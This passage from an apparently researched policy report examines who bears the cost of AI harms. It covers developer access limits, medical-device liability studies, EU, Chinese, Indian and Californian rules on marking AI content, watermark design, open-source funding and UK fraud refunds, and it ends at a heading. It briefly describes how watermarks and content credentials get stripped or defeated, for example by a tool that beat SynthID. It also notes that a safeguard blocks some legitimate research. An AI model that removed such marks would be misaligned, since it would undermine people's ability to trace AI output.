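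Less than three months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, built on the same underlying model. When a user asks for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to catch some legitimate scientific and security work too, at least at first. Honest researchers therefore get worse answers because of the safeguard. The system also reroutes attempts at distillation (training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers), which mainly protects Anthropic's own business.

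OpenAI faced a similar problem and chose wider access. It planned to open its cyber tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for cyber* that defenders should get the best tools first because many capable models, some open-weight, would soon be available anyway. It also pointed out that a request to find vulnerabilities in code can come from the code's owner or from an attacker.

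Both companies are American and face much the same law, so legal exposure can't easily explain why one admitted about 40 organisations and the other thousands of people. Differences in the models might explain part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from what each company's leaders believe and how they want to make money. Those motives are hard to separate, because a company that sells to banks and governments also profits from a reputation for caution.

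### Where no developer seems to have changed anything

The harmed people in the table were mostly customers, or they had a lobby, a lawyer or a seat in the Senate. Those who receive unwanted AI output had to adapt by themselves. Clarkesworld closed its submissions, arXiv stopped taking most review articles, and Deezer built a detector. No developer seems to have announced a change to a model in response to any of these cases. GitHub let projects limit pull requests, but it hosts those projects and had its own interest in doing so.

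This silence is hard to interpret. A developer may have changed something without announcing it, and companies rarely publish a decision to do nothing. People who aren't customers can also benefit from improvements that customers paid for. For example, more accurate models probably spared curl most of its made-up reports, and its maintainers paid nothing for them. But customers have no reason to pay for a reduction in the number of accurate reports.

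The eight cases are also a biased sample, because the table includes only cases where a change followed. Many lawsuits and public complaints have led to no visible change, and nobody has counted them. The table can show that pressure sometimes precedes prevention, but not how often pressure leads to it.

### What happened to medical devices

Medicine provides better evidence, because American patients have sued device makers for decades and public records show what the makers did next. Galasso and Luo have used these records in three studies, and the results differed depending on who was liable.

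*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) compared US states that capped damages for pain and suffering with states that did not, from 1985 to 2005. Under a cap, a doctor faces less liability for harming a patient. Inventors in states with caps filed about 14% fewer patents for medical instruments, with most of the decline appearing after five years. Patents for non-medical measuring and testing instruments did not fall, which suggests that a general slowdown in those states was not the cause.

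The explanation is that liable doctors buy safer equipment. In the model, a doctor values a device at

b − r × L

where b is the benefit to the patient, r is the chance of a bad outcome, and L is what such an outcome would cost the doctor in claims, time and reputation. Suppose that an old device has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 4%, while a new one has a benefit of 9.5 and a risk of 1%. If L is 100, the new device is worth 8.5 to the doctor and the old one 6, so she buys the new one. If a cap cuts L to 10, the values are 9.4 and 9.6, and she keeps the old one. The inventor of the safer device has lost a customer.

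The data fit this account fairly well. The decline was large in surgery and orthopaedics, where patients often sue, and too small to distinguish from chance in dentistry and optics. The decline didn't affect the most and least cited patents, so caps may do little to the inventions that matter most. For AI, the result suggests that making a hospital or law firm liable for its use of a model could increase demand for safer models, as Hay and Spier's theory predicts for customers who can pay.

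### When the supplier leaves

Liability had the opposite effect when it fell on a supplier that could do little about the harm. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants broke apart in patients' jaws. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million, while its total sales for this use were a few thousand dollars.

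DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. In a survey at the time, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly for fear of being sued. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out the jaw and breast implants that had caused the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American firms' patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from suppliers abroad.

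Galasso and Luo's model explains why a supplier would leave instead of raising its price. Buyers value a unit of material at anything from 0 to 1 after their own costs, and the supplier expects to pay l in liability on each unit. The most profitable price is

p = (1 + l)/2

With no liability, the price is 0.5 and half the buyers buy. When liability costs the supplier l = 0.4 per sale, the price rises to 0.7 and only 30% buy, so the supplier loses 40% of its customers and their products disappear. Once l exceeds 1, no buyer would pay enough to cover it, and the supplier withdraws. The supplier loses little by withdrawing if it earns nearly all its money elsewhere, and DuPont's own patenting did not fall.

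In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting began to recover four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the devices that were never developed at $4.1 billion a year or more. That figure isn't the net cost of liability, because they didn't estimate how many injuries those devices would have caused.

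They say the same could happen in AI, because harms are hard to predict and many firms that build on large suppliers' products are small and could go bankrupt. A developer that had to pay for every medical start-up's mistakes might refuse to sell to medical start-ups. Character.AI's restrictions on teenagers were a similar withdrawal, though from its own users. But DuPont could not have made the implants safer by changing its polymer, whereas a developer can retrain a model or add a filter. The case for exempting DuPont therefore applies best to developers whose models were safe until somebody else altered them.

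### When the maker is sued

The latest study covers lawsuits most like those against OpenAI, because the defendants made the products. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen faced large groups of federal lawsuits, totaling more than 215,000 cases. During the litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant was about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new device of the same kind. Competitors selling that kind of device also slowed down, but less.

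The decline did not spread to other products, ended soon after the litigation did, and did not affect patenting. Devices that firms introduced during and after the litigation were less likely to appear in reports of deaths and injuries. So the lawsuits seem to have slowed companies for some years and made their products safer. The evidence covers only 28 of more than 2,000 product categories, all of them in large firms, and reports of injuries are an imperfect measure of danger.

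From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration let makers in about 100 product categories report some injuries and malfunctions to a database that the public couldn't see. Galasso and Luo used this secrecy to test whether public reports affected litigation, and found that they made lawsuits more likely. If AI developers had to publish incidents, victims would presumably find it easier to sue, but developers would also have a new reason to avoid classifying events as incidents.

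All three studies measure patents or new products, not spending on prevention. The injured people were patients who knew which device was in their body and had losses serious enough to sue over. A shopper cheated by an AI video has neither that knowledge nor such a serious loss, so the same liability rule would probably have less effect, good or bad, on an AI developer.

### Measuring the effect on AI

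No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared AI developers' safety spending, or how often their models refuse requests, with their legal exposure. De Chiara and colleagues predict that liability would make a developer invest in accuracy, but their analysis is only theoretical. Spending is hard to study because developers seldom say how much of their budget goes to safety, and one engineer's work may make a model both safer and more useful.

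Refusals are easier to measure, since anyone can send a model the same requests every month. OpenAI already publishes how often its models complete sensitive security requests at different levels of access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Those rates depend on which users OpenAI has approved, not on whether anyone could sue it.

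A researcher could instead use a change in the law, as Galasso and Luo did with damage caps. Minnesota's ban on tools that undress people in images was in force only from August 1 to October 2, 2026, so someone with saved test results from Minnesota and a neighbouring state could compare them. The difference might be misleadingly small, because a developer that improves its filter for Minnesota will often install it everywhere. Comparing image tools that the law covers with other AI products from the same companies would avoid that problem, provided nothing else changed for only one group. The EU's ban, which began on December 2, could also be studied, but only if researchers tested the same tools before that date.

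## Marking and labelling AI content: who does the work

A second EU rule took full effect on December 2, 2026, the day the EU's ban on nudification tools began. It requires companies that offer generative AI in the EU to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. Such a mark is a form of provenance, information about where content came from and how it was made or altered.

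The main argument for marking AI content is that marking it at the source takes less work than detecting it later. A company that generates a video knows that AI made it and can record that fact with almost no effort. Everyone who receives the video later has to guess or, like Deezer, build a detector. If the company marks the video once, every platform, editor and viewer can read the mark.

The saving depends on a common format. If thirteen AI companies each used a private format, each of five platforms would have to install thirteen readers, or 65 in all. If the companies all wrote the same format, each platform would need only one.

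### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content, such as the time a phone took a photo. The main provenance standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, news organisations and AI developers. Users see it as Content Credentials.

An image generator that follows the standard writes a short record stating which tool made the image, when, and that the tool was AI. It adds a hash of the image data, which changes if anyone alters a single pixel. It then signs the record with a secret key. A platform that receives the file recomputes the hash and checks the signature against the company's public certificate. If both match, nobody has changed the image or the record since the signing. An editing program can add a second signed record that refers to the first, so the file includes its history.

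The signature proves who signed the record but doesn't prove that the record is true. According to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), Google's Pixel 10 phone signs every photo. It would presumably also sign a photo of a screen showing an AI image.

Deletion is a bigger problem than forgery, because altering a signed record breaks the signature, while removing the record leaves an ordinary file. Records are often removed without any intent to deceive. They are lost when platforms compress uploads into their own formats or when someone takes a screenshot. Make Influence, a marketing company, notes that most large platforms use the record to apply their own label and then discard it. If a viewer downloads the video and posts it elsewhere, the next platform gets neither the record nor the label.

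### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal in the content itself, so it can survive when a platform discards the metadata. Google's SynthID changes the pixels of an image by amounts too small for people to notice. One neural network adds the pattern and another looks for it. Massin (2026) writes in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Google has been working on the technology with companies including Apple, ElevenLabs, NVIDIA and OpenAI.

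A text watermark changes the model's choice of words. A method published by University of Maryland researchers in 2023 uses a secret key to split the model's vocabulary at random into favoured and other tokens (words or pieces of words) before each new token. The model is then slightly more likely to choose a favoured one. Readers can't see the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the favoured tokens. SynthID uses a more elaborate version of this idea.

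Suppose a watermark favours half the vocabulary, and watermarked text uses favoured tokens 65% of the time. A watermarked text of 200 tokens would then contain about 130 favoured tokens. Ordinary writing would contain about 100, and would reach 130 by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. Shorter texts are much harder to identify. A watermarked text of 50 tokens would contain about 33 favoured tokens, which ordinary writing reaches about once in 60 texts. Editing also makes detection harder. If someone rewrites half of the 200 tokens, the count falls to about 115, which ordinary writing reaches about once in 50 texts.

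Image watermarks can fail too. Researchers at the University of Waterloo reported in 2025 that their tool UnMarker defeated image watermarks, including SynthID, more than half the time, and that using it required no knowledge of how the watermarks worked. Public detectors also help forgers, who can keep altering an image until the detector finds nothing. But platforms can't use a mark that only the developer can test for. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, looked for detectors from thirteen companies. It found six and fooled five of them.

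### A million uploads

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads, 10% of them made by AI. It detects marks on 90% of the AI uploads and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It labels 90,000 uploads correctly and 9,000 wrongly, and misses 10,000 AI uploads. About one in eleven labels is therefore on something a person made. These results change a lot with the assumptions.

| AI share of uploads | AI uploads caught | False alarms | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share of labels that are wrong |
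|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 10% | 33% | 1% | 33,000 | 9,000 | 21% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.01% | 90,000 | 90 | 0.1% |

The 33% in the second row is roughly what an audit of five platforms found in 2025. The 0.01% in the last row is the false-alarm rate Deezer reports for its music detector. A platform that reads signed records should have even fewer false alarms, since an ordinary photo doesn't get a valid signature by accident. False alarms come mainly from software that guesses from the look or sound of a file, and platforms need that software only for uploads without a mark.

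Missed uploads are also a problem, because once people get used to labels, they may take an unlabelled video for a real one. About 1% of the unlabelled uploads are AI-made in the first row, and 7% in the second.

### What the EU requires, and of whom

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains four transparency duties. Under the Act, a provider is a company that offers an AI system under its own name, whether it trained the model or built an app on somebody else's. A deployer is a person or firm that uses the system professionally, such as an advertising agency.

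| Duty | Who has to act | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Providers of chatbots and agents | When it is obvious |
| Mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it | Providers of generators | Light editing, translation, source code |
| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by their bodily features | Professional users | Some police work |
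| Label deepfakes, and AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Professional users | A lighter label for art and satire; none for text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for |

Everyone must receive this information clearly, no later than when they first encounter the system or the content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on July 20, 2026, explain how it interprets each duty. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

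The Commission defines deepfakes broadly enough to include an AI image that makes a product look better than the real one, and a realistic invented influencer testing a sponsored product. The robe ads and Harry Chang's supplement video would both need a visible label. Chang lives in New Zealand, but the duty covers people abroad who post deepfakes on the open internet. Earning money regularly from the activity makes it professional.

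Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons has no duty to label it, even if they post it on social media, but the company whose tool they used must still mark the file.

The rules help software maintainers by requiring an AI agent that writes to them to reveal that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. They don't require a mark on the code the agent submits or on the comments inside that code. A maintainer would have to review the code even if it were marked.

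Providers that fail to mark AI content, and professional users that fail to label it, risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. Both ceilings are less than half of those for breaking the ban on nudification tools, which *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) discusses alongside the marking duty.

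The four duties began on August 2, 2026, but generators already on the market had until December 2 to start marking. Nobody has to mark or label pictures, audio or video from before August 2. Enforcement is at an early stage. Poland's AI office, which opened on October 28, was the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The same article reports that the EU's common technical standards for marking are unfinished.

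### The Code of Practice

Until those standards exist, companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on June 10. According to Reed Smith (2026), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, judged it adequate on July 8 and 9. Signing is not a safe harbour, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). Regulators can still investigate signatories, though they will probably ask companies that haven't signed for more evidence.

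Companies that sign the Code's provider section must generally add both signed metadata and a hidden watermark, because neither is sufficient alone. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, points out that only C2PA fits the Code's description of the metadata, although the Code never mentions C2PA by name.

Text usually can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and it is needed only for texts of more than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The statistics above help explain the threshold, but many phishing emails are shorter. Anthropic set out in August how it would mark Claude's text. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

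Signatories must also provide a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use, except by regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers. If a user feeds a marked picture into a signatory's system, the system should keep the mark where it can. By February 2, 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared detector or a public signal in the file that shows which detector to use. Until then, a fact-checker has to try each company's tool in turn.

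Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that there are no common benchmarks yet, so providers will at first test their marks with their own methods. A company can then report a high detection rate by testing on lightly compressed images and leaving out screenshots.

The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed by November 18. Of these, 103 signed the provider section and 219 signed the section for professional users. The provider list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which publishes open-weight image models. xAI, Midjourney, TikTok and the song generators Suno and Udio are missing. Of the companies behind the four tools that Chang used, only Google had signed. Companies that haven't signed still have the same legal duty and may meet it another way.

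### Platforms that only host

A social network that only distributes other people's AI content has no duty under Article 50 of the AI Act. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people see them, but it can't fine them under the Act for deleting every mark when content is uploaded. The largest platforms do have to reduce serious risks under the Digital Services Act, which lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. Platforms can also offer uploaders a labelling tool, and a professional user who applies it correctly has met their own duty.

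The EU has therefore made marking AI content compulsory and left labelling by platforms largely voluntary. Platforms have reasons to do some labelling anyway, since labels help them keep viewers and advertisers, as YouTube's steps against slop suggest. Reinisch (2026) warns in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that a growing number of labels could overwhelm people. That is a fair concern about design, though it comes from Meta, which would have to display many of the labels.

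### China, India and California

China's labelling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, spread the work across almost everyone involved. AI services must put hidden metadata in their files and a visible label on content that might mislead the public. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata. They must tell viewers that AI made the content if they find metadata, that AI may have made it if only the uploader says so, and that they suspect AI made it if only their own software finds signs of AI. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label. Billo reports that on April 28, 2026 the Chinese internet regulator warned three ByteDance AI services over missing labels and ordered them to fix the problem.

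India amended its internet rules in February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic media must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies the tool. Large social networks must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label synthetic posts. A platform that knowingly fails to do so can lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts. The rules also require AI services to take reasonable technical steps to prevent unlawful output, such as non-consensual intimate images.

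California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users, and covers images, audio and video but not text. These companies must embed a hidden mark containing the company's name, the system's name and a unique identifier, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detector. The penalty is $5,000 a day for each violation, so a single violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, a small sum for a large developer. A 2025 amendment postponed the start to August 2, 2026 and added duties for large platforms from January 1, 2027.

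| Place | Who marks | Who detects | Who must preserve marks | Who displays a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI services | AI services supply a detector | Signatories' AI systems; hosts only encouraged | Professional users, for deepfakes and some text |
| China | AI services | Platforms | Everyone | AI services, platforms and uploaders |
| India | AI services | Large platforms | AI services and platforms | AI services and large platforms |
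| California | Large AI services | AI services supply a detector; large platforms from 2027 | Large platforms from 2027 | Users, if they choose; large platforms from 2027 |

China and India require more of platforms than the EU does. Only platforms see a file just before the public does, so a mark is of little use unless they check for it. But a platform that could lose its legal protection over a missing label has a reason to label too much, which would harm people whose real photos are labelled as AI.

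### What audits found

Tests of the whole chain, from marking to labelling, have had poor results. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and video on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and again found inconsistent labelling, with LinkedIn and Pinterest doing best.

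Several small failures can add up to a result like this. The generator has to mark the file, the mark has to survive the upload, the platform has to look for that kind of mark, and it has to show a label. If each step works 75% of the time, only about 32% of AI posts get a label:

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.32

IPTC's analysis of the March audit shows how the third step fails. Instagram recognised some of Meta AI's pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because Meta writes the information in a different part of the file from the one they read. OpenAI and Google both use C2PA, yet Pinterest picked up only OpenAI's version. Such problems are cheap to fix, but Article 50 doesn't oblige the platforms to do so.

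The Washington Post posted a single Sora video on eight platforms. None kept the video's Content Credentials, and only YouTube gave any sign of its origin, according to the newspaper's report in the AI Incident Database. One video can't show how often this happens, but the loss of the credentials on all eight platforms suggests that it was normal.

Owning both the AI tools and the platform doesn't guarantee that a company will label AI content well. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, was concerned by reports that Meta labelled only a portion of what its own AI tools produced, according to techyes (2026). TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July, but Gutelle (2026) doubts that its efforts will change much while the app makes AI videos easy and profitable to post.

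Posts by people who want to mislead are labelled less often than the auditors' posts. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found AI-generated content in 24% of the misinformation posts it sampled on TikTok and 19% on YouTube. More than 83% of these had no label. Auditors choose tools that mark their output and leave the marks intact, but someone spreading false health advice can use a tool that adds no marks or remove the marks before posting.

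All these tests took place before the EU's deadline for older generators. The deadline should improve the first step, marking, since many tools did not mark their output at all. In *Missing the Mark*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) found that only 38% of the image generators they examined marked their output adequately.

### Does marking make developers prevent harm?

Marking moves some of the cost of detection to developers. If every AI submission to Clarkesworld in 2023 had carried a watermark, and the editors had had a free detector, they could have rejected most of the 500 AI stories without opening them. Developers would have paid for the marks and the detector, but they would still have had no reason to make their models refuse to write stories for people who wanted to submit them in bulk.

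A stronger claim is that marks make developers more careful, because harmful output can be traced to them. In the earlier example of $1,000,000 of harm, a developer expected to pay $60,000 when victims had a 20% chance of identifying its model. If marks raised that chance to 50%, the expected payment would rise to $150,000, and the developer would save money by buying a $100,000 safeguard that prevented all the harm.

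The EU's duty supports this effect only weakly, because a mark has to show that AI made the content but not which company's AI. For privacy reasons, the Commission also wants marking systems not to process information about the person who created the content. A C2PA signature does identify the signing company, though, and India and California go further than the EU by requiring an identifier for the tool. But better tracing helps only people with a legal claim. A maintainer who learns which model wrote a false bug report still can't recover compensation for the evening she lost to it.

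Traceability also puts developers that mark voluntarily at a disadvantage, because they would face legal claims that their rivals avoid by not marking. This is a good reason to make marking compulsory for all developers. The EU's rule leaves a gap because it requires an open-source system with an interface for generating pictures to mark them, but places no marking duty on someone who publishes only the model's weights. Anyone who builds a service on those weights must mark its output, but a person who runs them at home for private purposes has no such duty and can usually switch off any watermarking code that came with them. Developers can train a watermark into the weights, but users can retrain the weights to remove it.

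California's amendment partly addresses this gap. From 2027, websites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer ones that don't mark their output. This would make unmarked systems harder for casual users to get, though copies already on people's computers will keep producing unmarked files. If a scammer made 1,000 fake ads with tools that mark their output, platforms that detected 90% of the marks would label 900 of them, but only 450 if half the ads came from an unmarked model instead.

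Marks do little for the people shown in sexual deepfakes, since the women in Grok's images would have been no better off if xAI had marked every one. The Commission states that a label doesn't affect whether an image is legal. A mark could still help a platform act before the woman finds the picture herself. Software that detects both nudity and an AI mark in an upload could hold the picture until someone has checked for consent. That would work for pictures from a commercial service with a reliable watermark, but not for those from a modified model on a classmate's laptop.

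## Sharing the cost: funds, reimbursement rules and fees

Marks can show where a harmful output came from, but someone still has to deal with it. Lawsuits seldom make the developer pay, so companies and governments have tried other ways of sharing the cost. AI developers give money and model access to open-source projects, and banks in some countries must refund victims of certain frauds. Other possibilities include a tax on AI output, a fund that developers pay into, and a fee for submitting work that others must check.

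Such payments can be used to compensate the people who bear the cost now, and to get whoever causes the harm to cause less of it. The second use works only if the payment rises with the harm.

### A donation or a price per report

The 45 findings that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl in November show the difference. At four hours per finding and $72 an hour, roughly the rate in Contrast Security's example, checking them cost about $13,000. Suppose that Anthropic shared this cost by paying

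F + t × n

where F is a fixed donation, t is a charge per report and n is the number of reports. If F is $13,000 and t is zero, the money covers the team's time, but a 46th report costs Anthropic nothing more. If F is zero and t is $288, curl receives about the same amount. Anthropic could then have saved some $11,500 by sending only the five findings that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities, provided it could pick them out beforehand.

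Charging for reports could discourage useful ones. Anthropic also found curl's worst flaw in a long time, and curl's users got the benefit. If Anthropic had to pay for every report, it might scan fewer projects and leave the flaws for attackers to find. The companies that rely on the software have more reason to pay for checking accurate reports, and charging the sender makes more sense for careless ones.

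### What AI companies give open-source projects

Most of the help so far consists of fixed amounts, and most of it comes as credits for using the donor's own models.

| Giver | Amount | Purpose and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in cash | Project Glasswing: credits for approved organisations, cash for open-source foundations |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | $35 million in credits | Patching live flaws, automating repairs, making projects resistant to whole classes of attack |
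| Anthropic, January 2026 | $1.5 million over two years | Python Software Foundation, mainly for security |
| Seven companies, March 2026 | $12.5 million | Two security initiatives at the Linux Foundation |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | $10 million in credits | Defensive security work |
| Sentry, 2026 | $1 million | Maintainers and foundations |

Project Glasswing gave $2.5 million to two Linux Foundation initiatives and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation (Linux Foundation, *Introducing Project Glasswing*). The project added about 150 organisations to its first 50 or so (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic's August grants will start with a few large pilot projects (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Anthropic also gave $1.5 million to the Python Software Foundation (Willison, *Anthropic invests $1.5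 million in the Python Software Foundation*, 2026). Sentry, which sells error-monitoring software, gave $1 million to open source maintainers, up from a budget of $750,000 (Miricioiu, *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*, 2026). OpenAI's cybersecurity programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, mainly offer defenders its models.

Excluding its part of the joint $12.5 million, Anthropic has announced about $25 in credits for every dollar in cash. Credits cost the donor less than their face value, and they can pay for finding flaws or drafting repairs but not for volunteers' time. When the Linux Foundation announced the joint grant, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said that money alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams. He thought the foundation's staff could help maintainers sort the reports.

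The money also reaches projects unevenly. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024 and the Apache Software Foundation $2.4 million, according to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). Anthropic's $1.5 million equals more than 60% of Apache's 2024 total. That money opened a programme for which Apache hopes to raise $10 million over at least three years. Most companies that use open-source software pay nothing for it, because they can use it whether or not they pay.

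### How the help compares with the work

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. Openwall (2026) preserves the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
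| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Patches always lag behind reports, and some reports are wrong or describe flaws that aren't worth fixing. Even so, the backlog tripled during the months when most of the donations arrived.

Compensating maintainers would cost fairly little. At $72 an hour, reading all 5,087 reports would cost about $1.5 million if each took four hours. Reading the reports and making the repairs would cost about $5.9 million if each took two working days. Anthropic could easily afford this, and its cash gifts to date come close to the higher figure. But the gifts went to foundations, so the money may never reach many of the 680 projects, and other people's AI tools send reports too. More funding also can't quickly increase the number of people who know a particular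 piece of code well enough to repair it.

### Sending finished work

A company can also do some of the maintainers' work before it sends a report. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce the flaws its models find, discard false ones and write up the rest. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of almost 38,000 candidates and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. Over 4,000 of the confirmed flaws had not yet gone to maintainers through this route, partly because the reviewers could not keep up.

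Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends projects reports no person has checked. curl joined in the autumn. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human checking as the bottleneck. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, objects that the service solves Anthropic's problem by leaving the sorting to maintainers. Joining is voluntary, though, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service for projects that already keep up with their serious flaws. The service accepts mainly established projects that matter for security. For both reasons, a small, overworked project is unlikely to benefit.

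In August, the Apache Software Foundation's security staff used Anthropic's model to scan 230 code repositories in three days, after projects had described the threats they wanted to guard against. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) argues that if AI-generated reports are coming anyway, the foundation should produce them on the projects' terms. This means the same organisation once again decides whether to scan and checks the reports, though its projects still have to do the repairs.

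In November, GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, described a pilot of a more complete service. Wolf and Cochran (2026) write in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six projects. GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each flaw and proposed a repair, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99, and 14 of the fixes were in official releases.

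The pilot's 55 isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 629 out of 5,087, because Anthropic counts only fixes that maintainers have released. On that measure, the pilot reached 14% and Anthropic 12%. The pilot's projects had also already received money from a GitHub fund. Stronger evidence comes from the Linux kernel, whose maintainers accepted 38 fixes after 59 reports from the same Microsoft lab (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*).

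The team spent about two days on each project, or between one and seven hours per report, depending on how many of its seven members took part. An ImageMagick maintainer said that he needed 30 minutes to an hour to understand an ordinary report before he could start on a repair, and that the new reports made him much faster. Microsoft therefore probably spent more time on the reports than it saved maintainers in reading them. The service saves time overall if it also spares maintainers the false reports and some of the repair work.

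### Coalitions and a government clearinghouse

*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) lists five projects that companies and foundations announced within about two months. IBM and Red Hat started Lightwell in May, with $5 billion, to secure the open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers use. Chainguard, a security company, introduced Athena in June, and a financial-sector group formed an alliance. The Linux Foundation announced Akrites at the end of June, and NVIDIA announced another alliance in July.

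Companies that depend on the software pay for much of this, which fits the argument that those who benefit from accurate reports should pay to check them. They will naturally look after the packages they use. Banks have told Chainguard that frontier models find flaws the banks aren't equipped to fix, so buying such a service may cost a bank less than hiring its own experts.

In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, with the federal cybersecurity agency, the Treasury, the Defense Department and private companies. A clearinghouse could spare projects like the Linux kernel duplicate reports from people who found the same bug independently, but only if reporters used it first, and someone would still have to repair the code. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, now gets about 70 security reports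 and enquiries a month, up from about nine. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### Fraud refunds in Britain

Britain's payment fraud rules are an example of dividing a cost automatically. Since October 7, 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The maximum is £85,000 per claim, and the sending firm may deduct up to £100 and must normally pay within five working days. Customers who were grossly negligent can lose the refund, unless they were vulnerable.

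If someone sends £2,000 for a car that doesn't exist, they get back at least £1,900, and the sending and receiving firms each bear up to £1,000. Before the rule, the receiving firm had little reason to refuse an account to a fraudster. Now it pays part of the loss from every theft that passes through one of its accounts, so closing fraudsters' accounts saves it money. The charge rises with the harm, and the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

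According to the regulator's figures, the rule works well as compensation. In its first nine months, victims got back about 88% of the losses it covers. Under a voluntary code in 2023, firms returned 62% of all losses of this type, though those losses included transfers the new rule doesn't cover. The effect on fraud is less clear. According to the banks' association, UK Finance, cases fell 8% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, but losses rose 12% to £257.5 million. The rule doesn't cover transfers abroad, which gives fraudsters a reason to ask for them.

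Most of these frauds start online, but neither the social network that showed the advertisement nor the company whose model made it contributes to the cost, so the incentive applies only to the last two firms in the chain.

### Rules in the EU, Singapore and Australia

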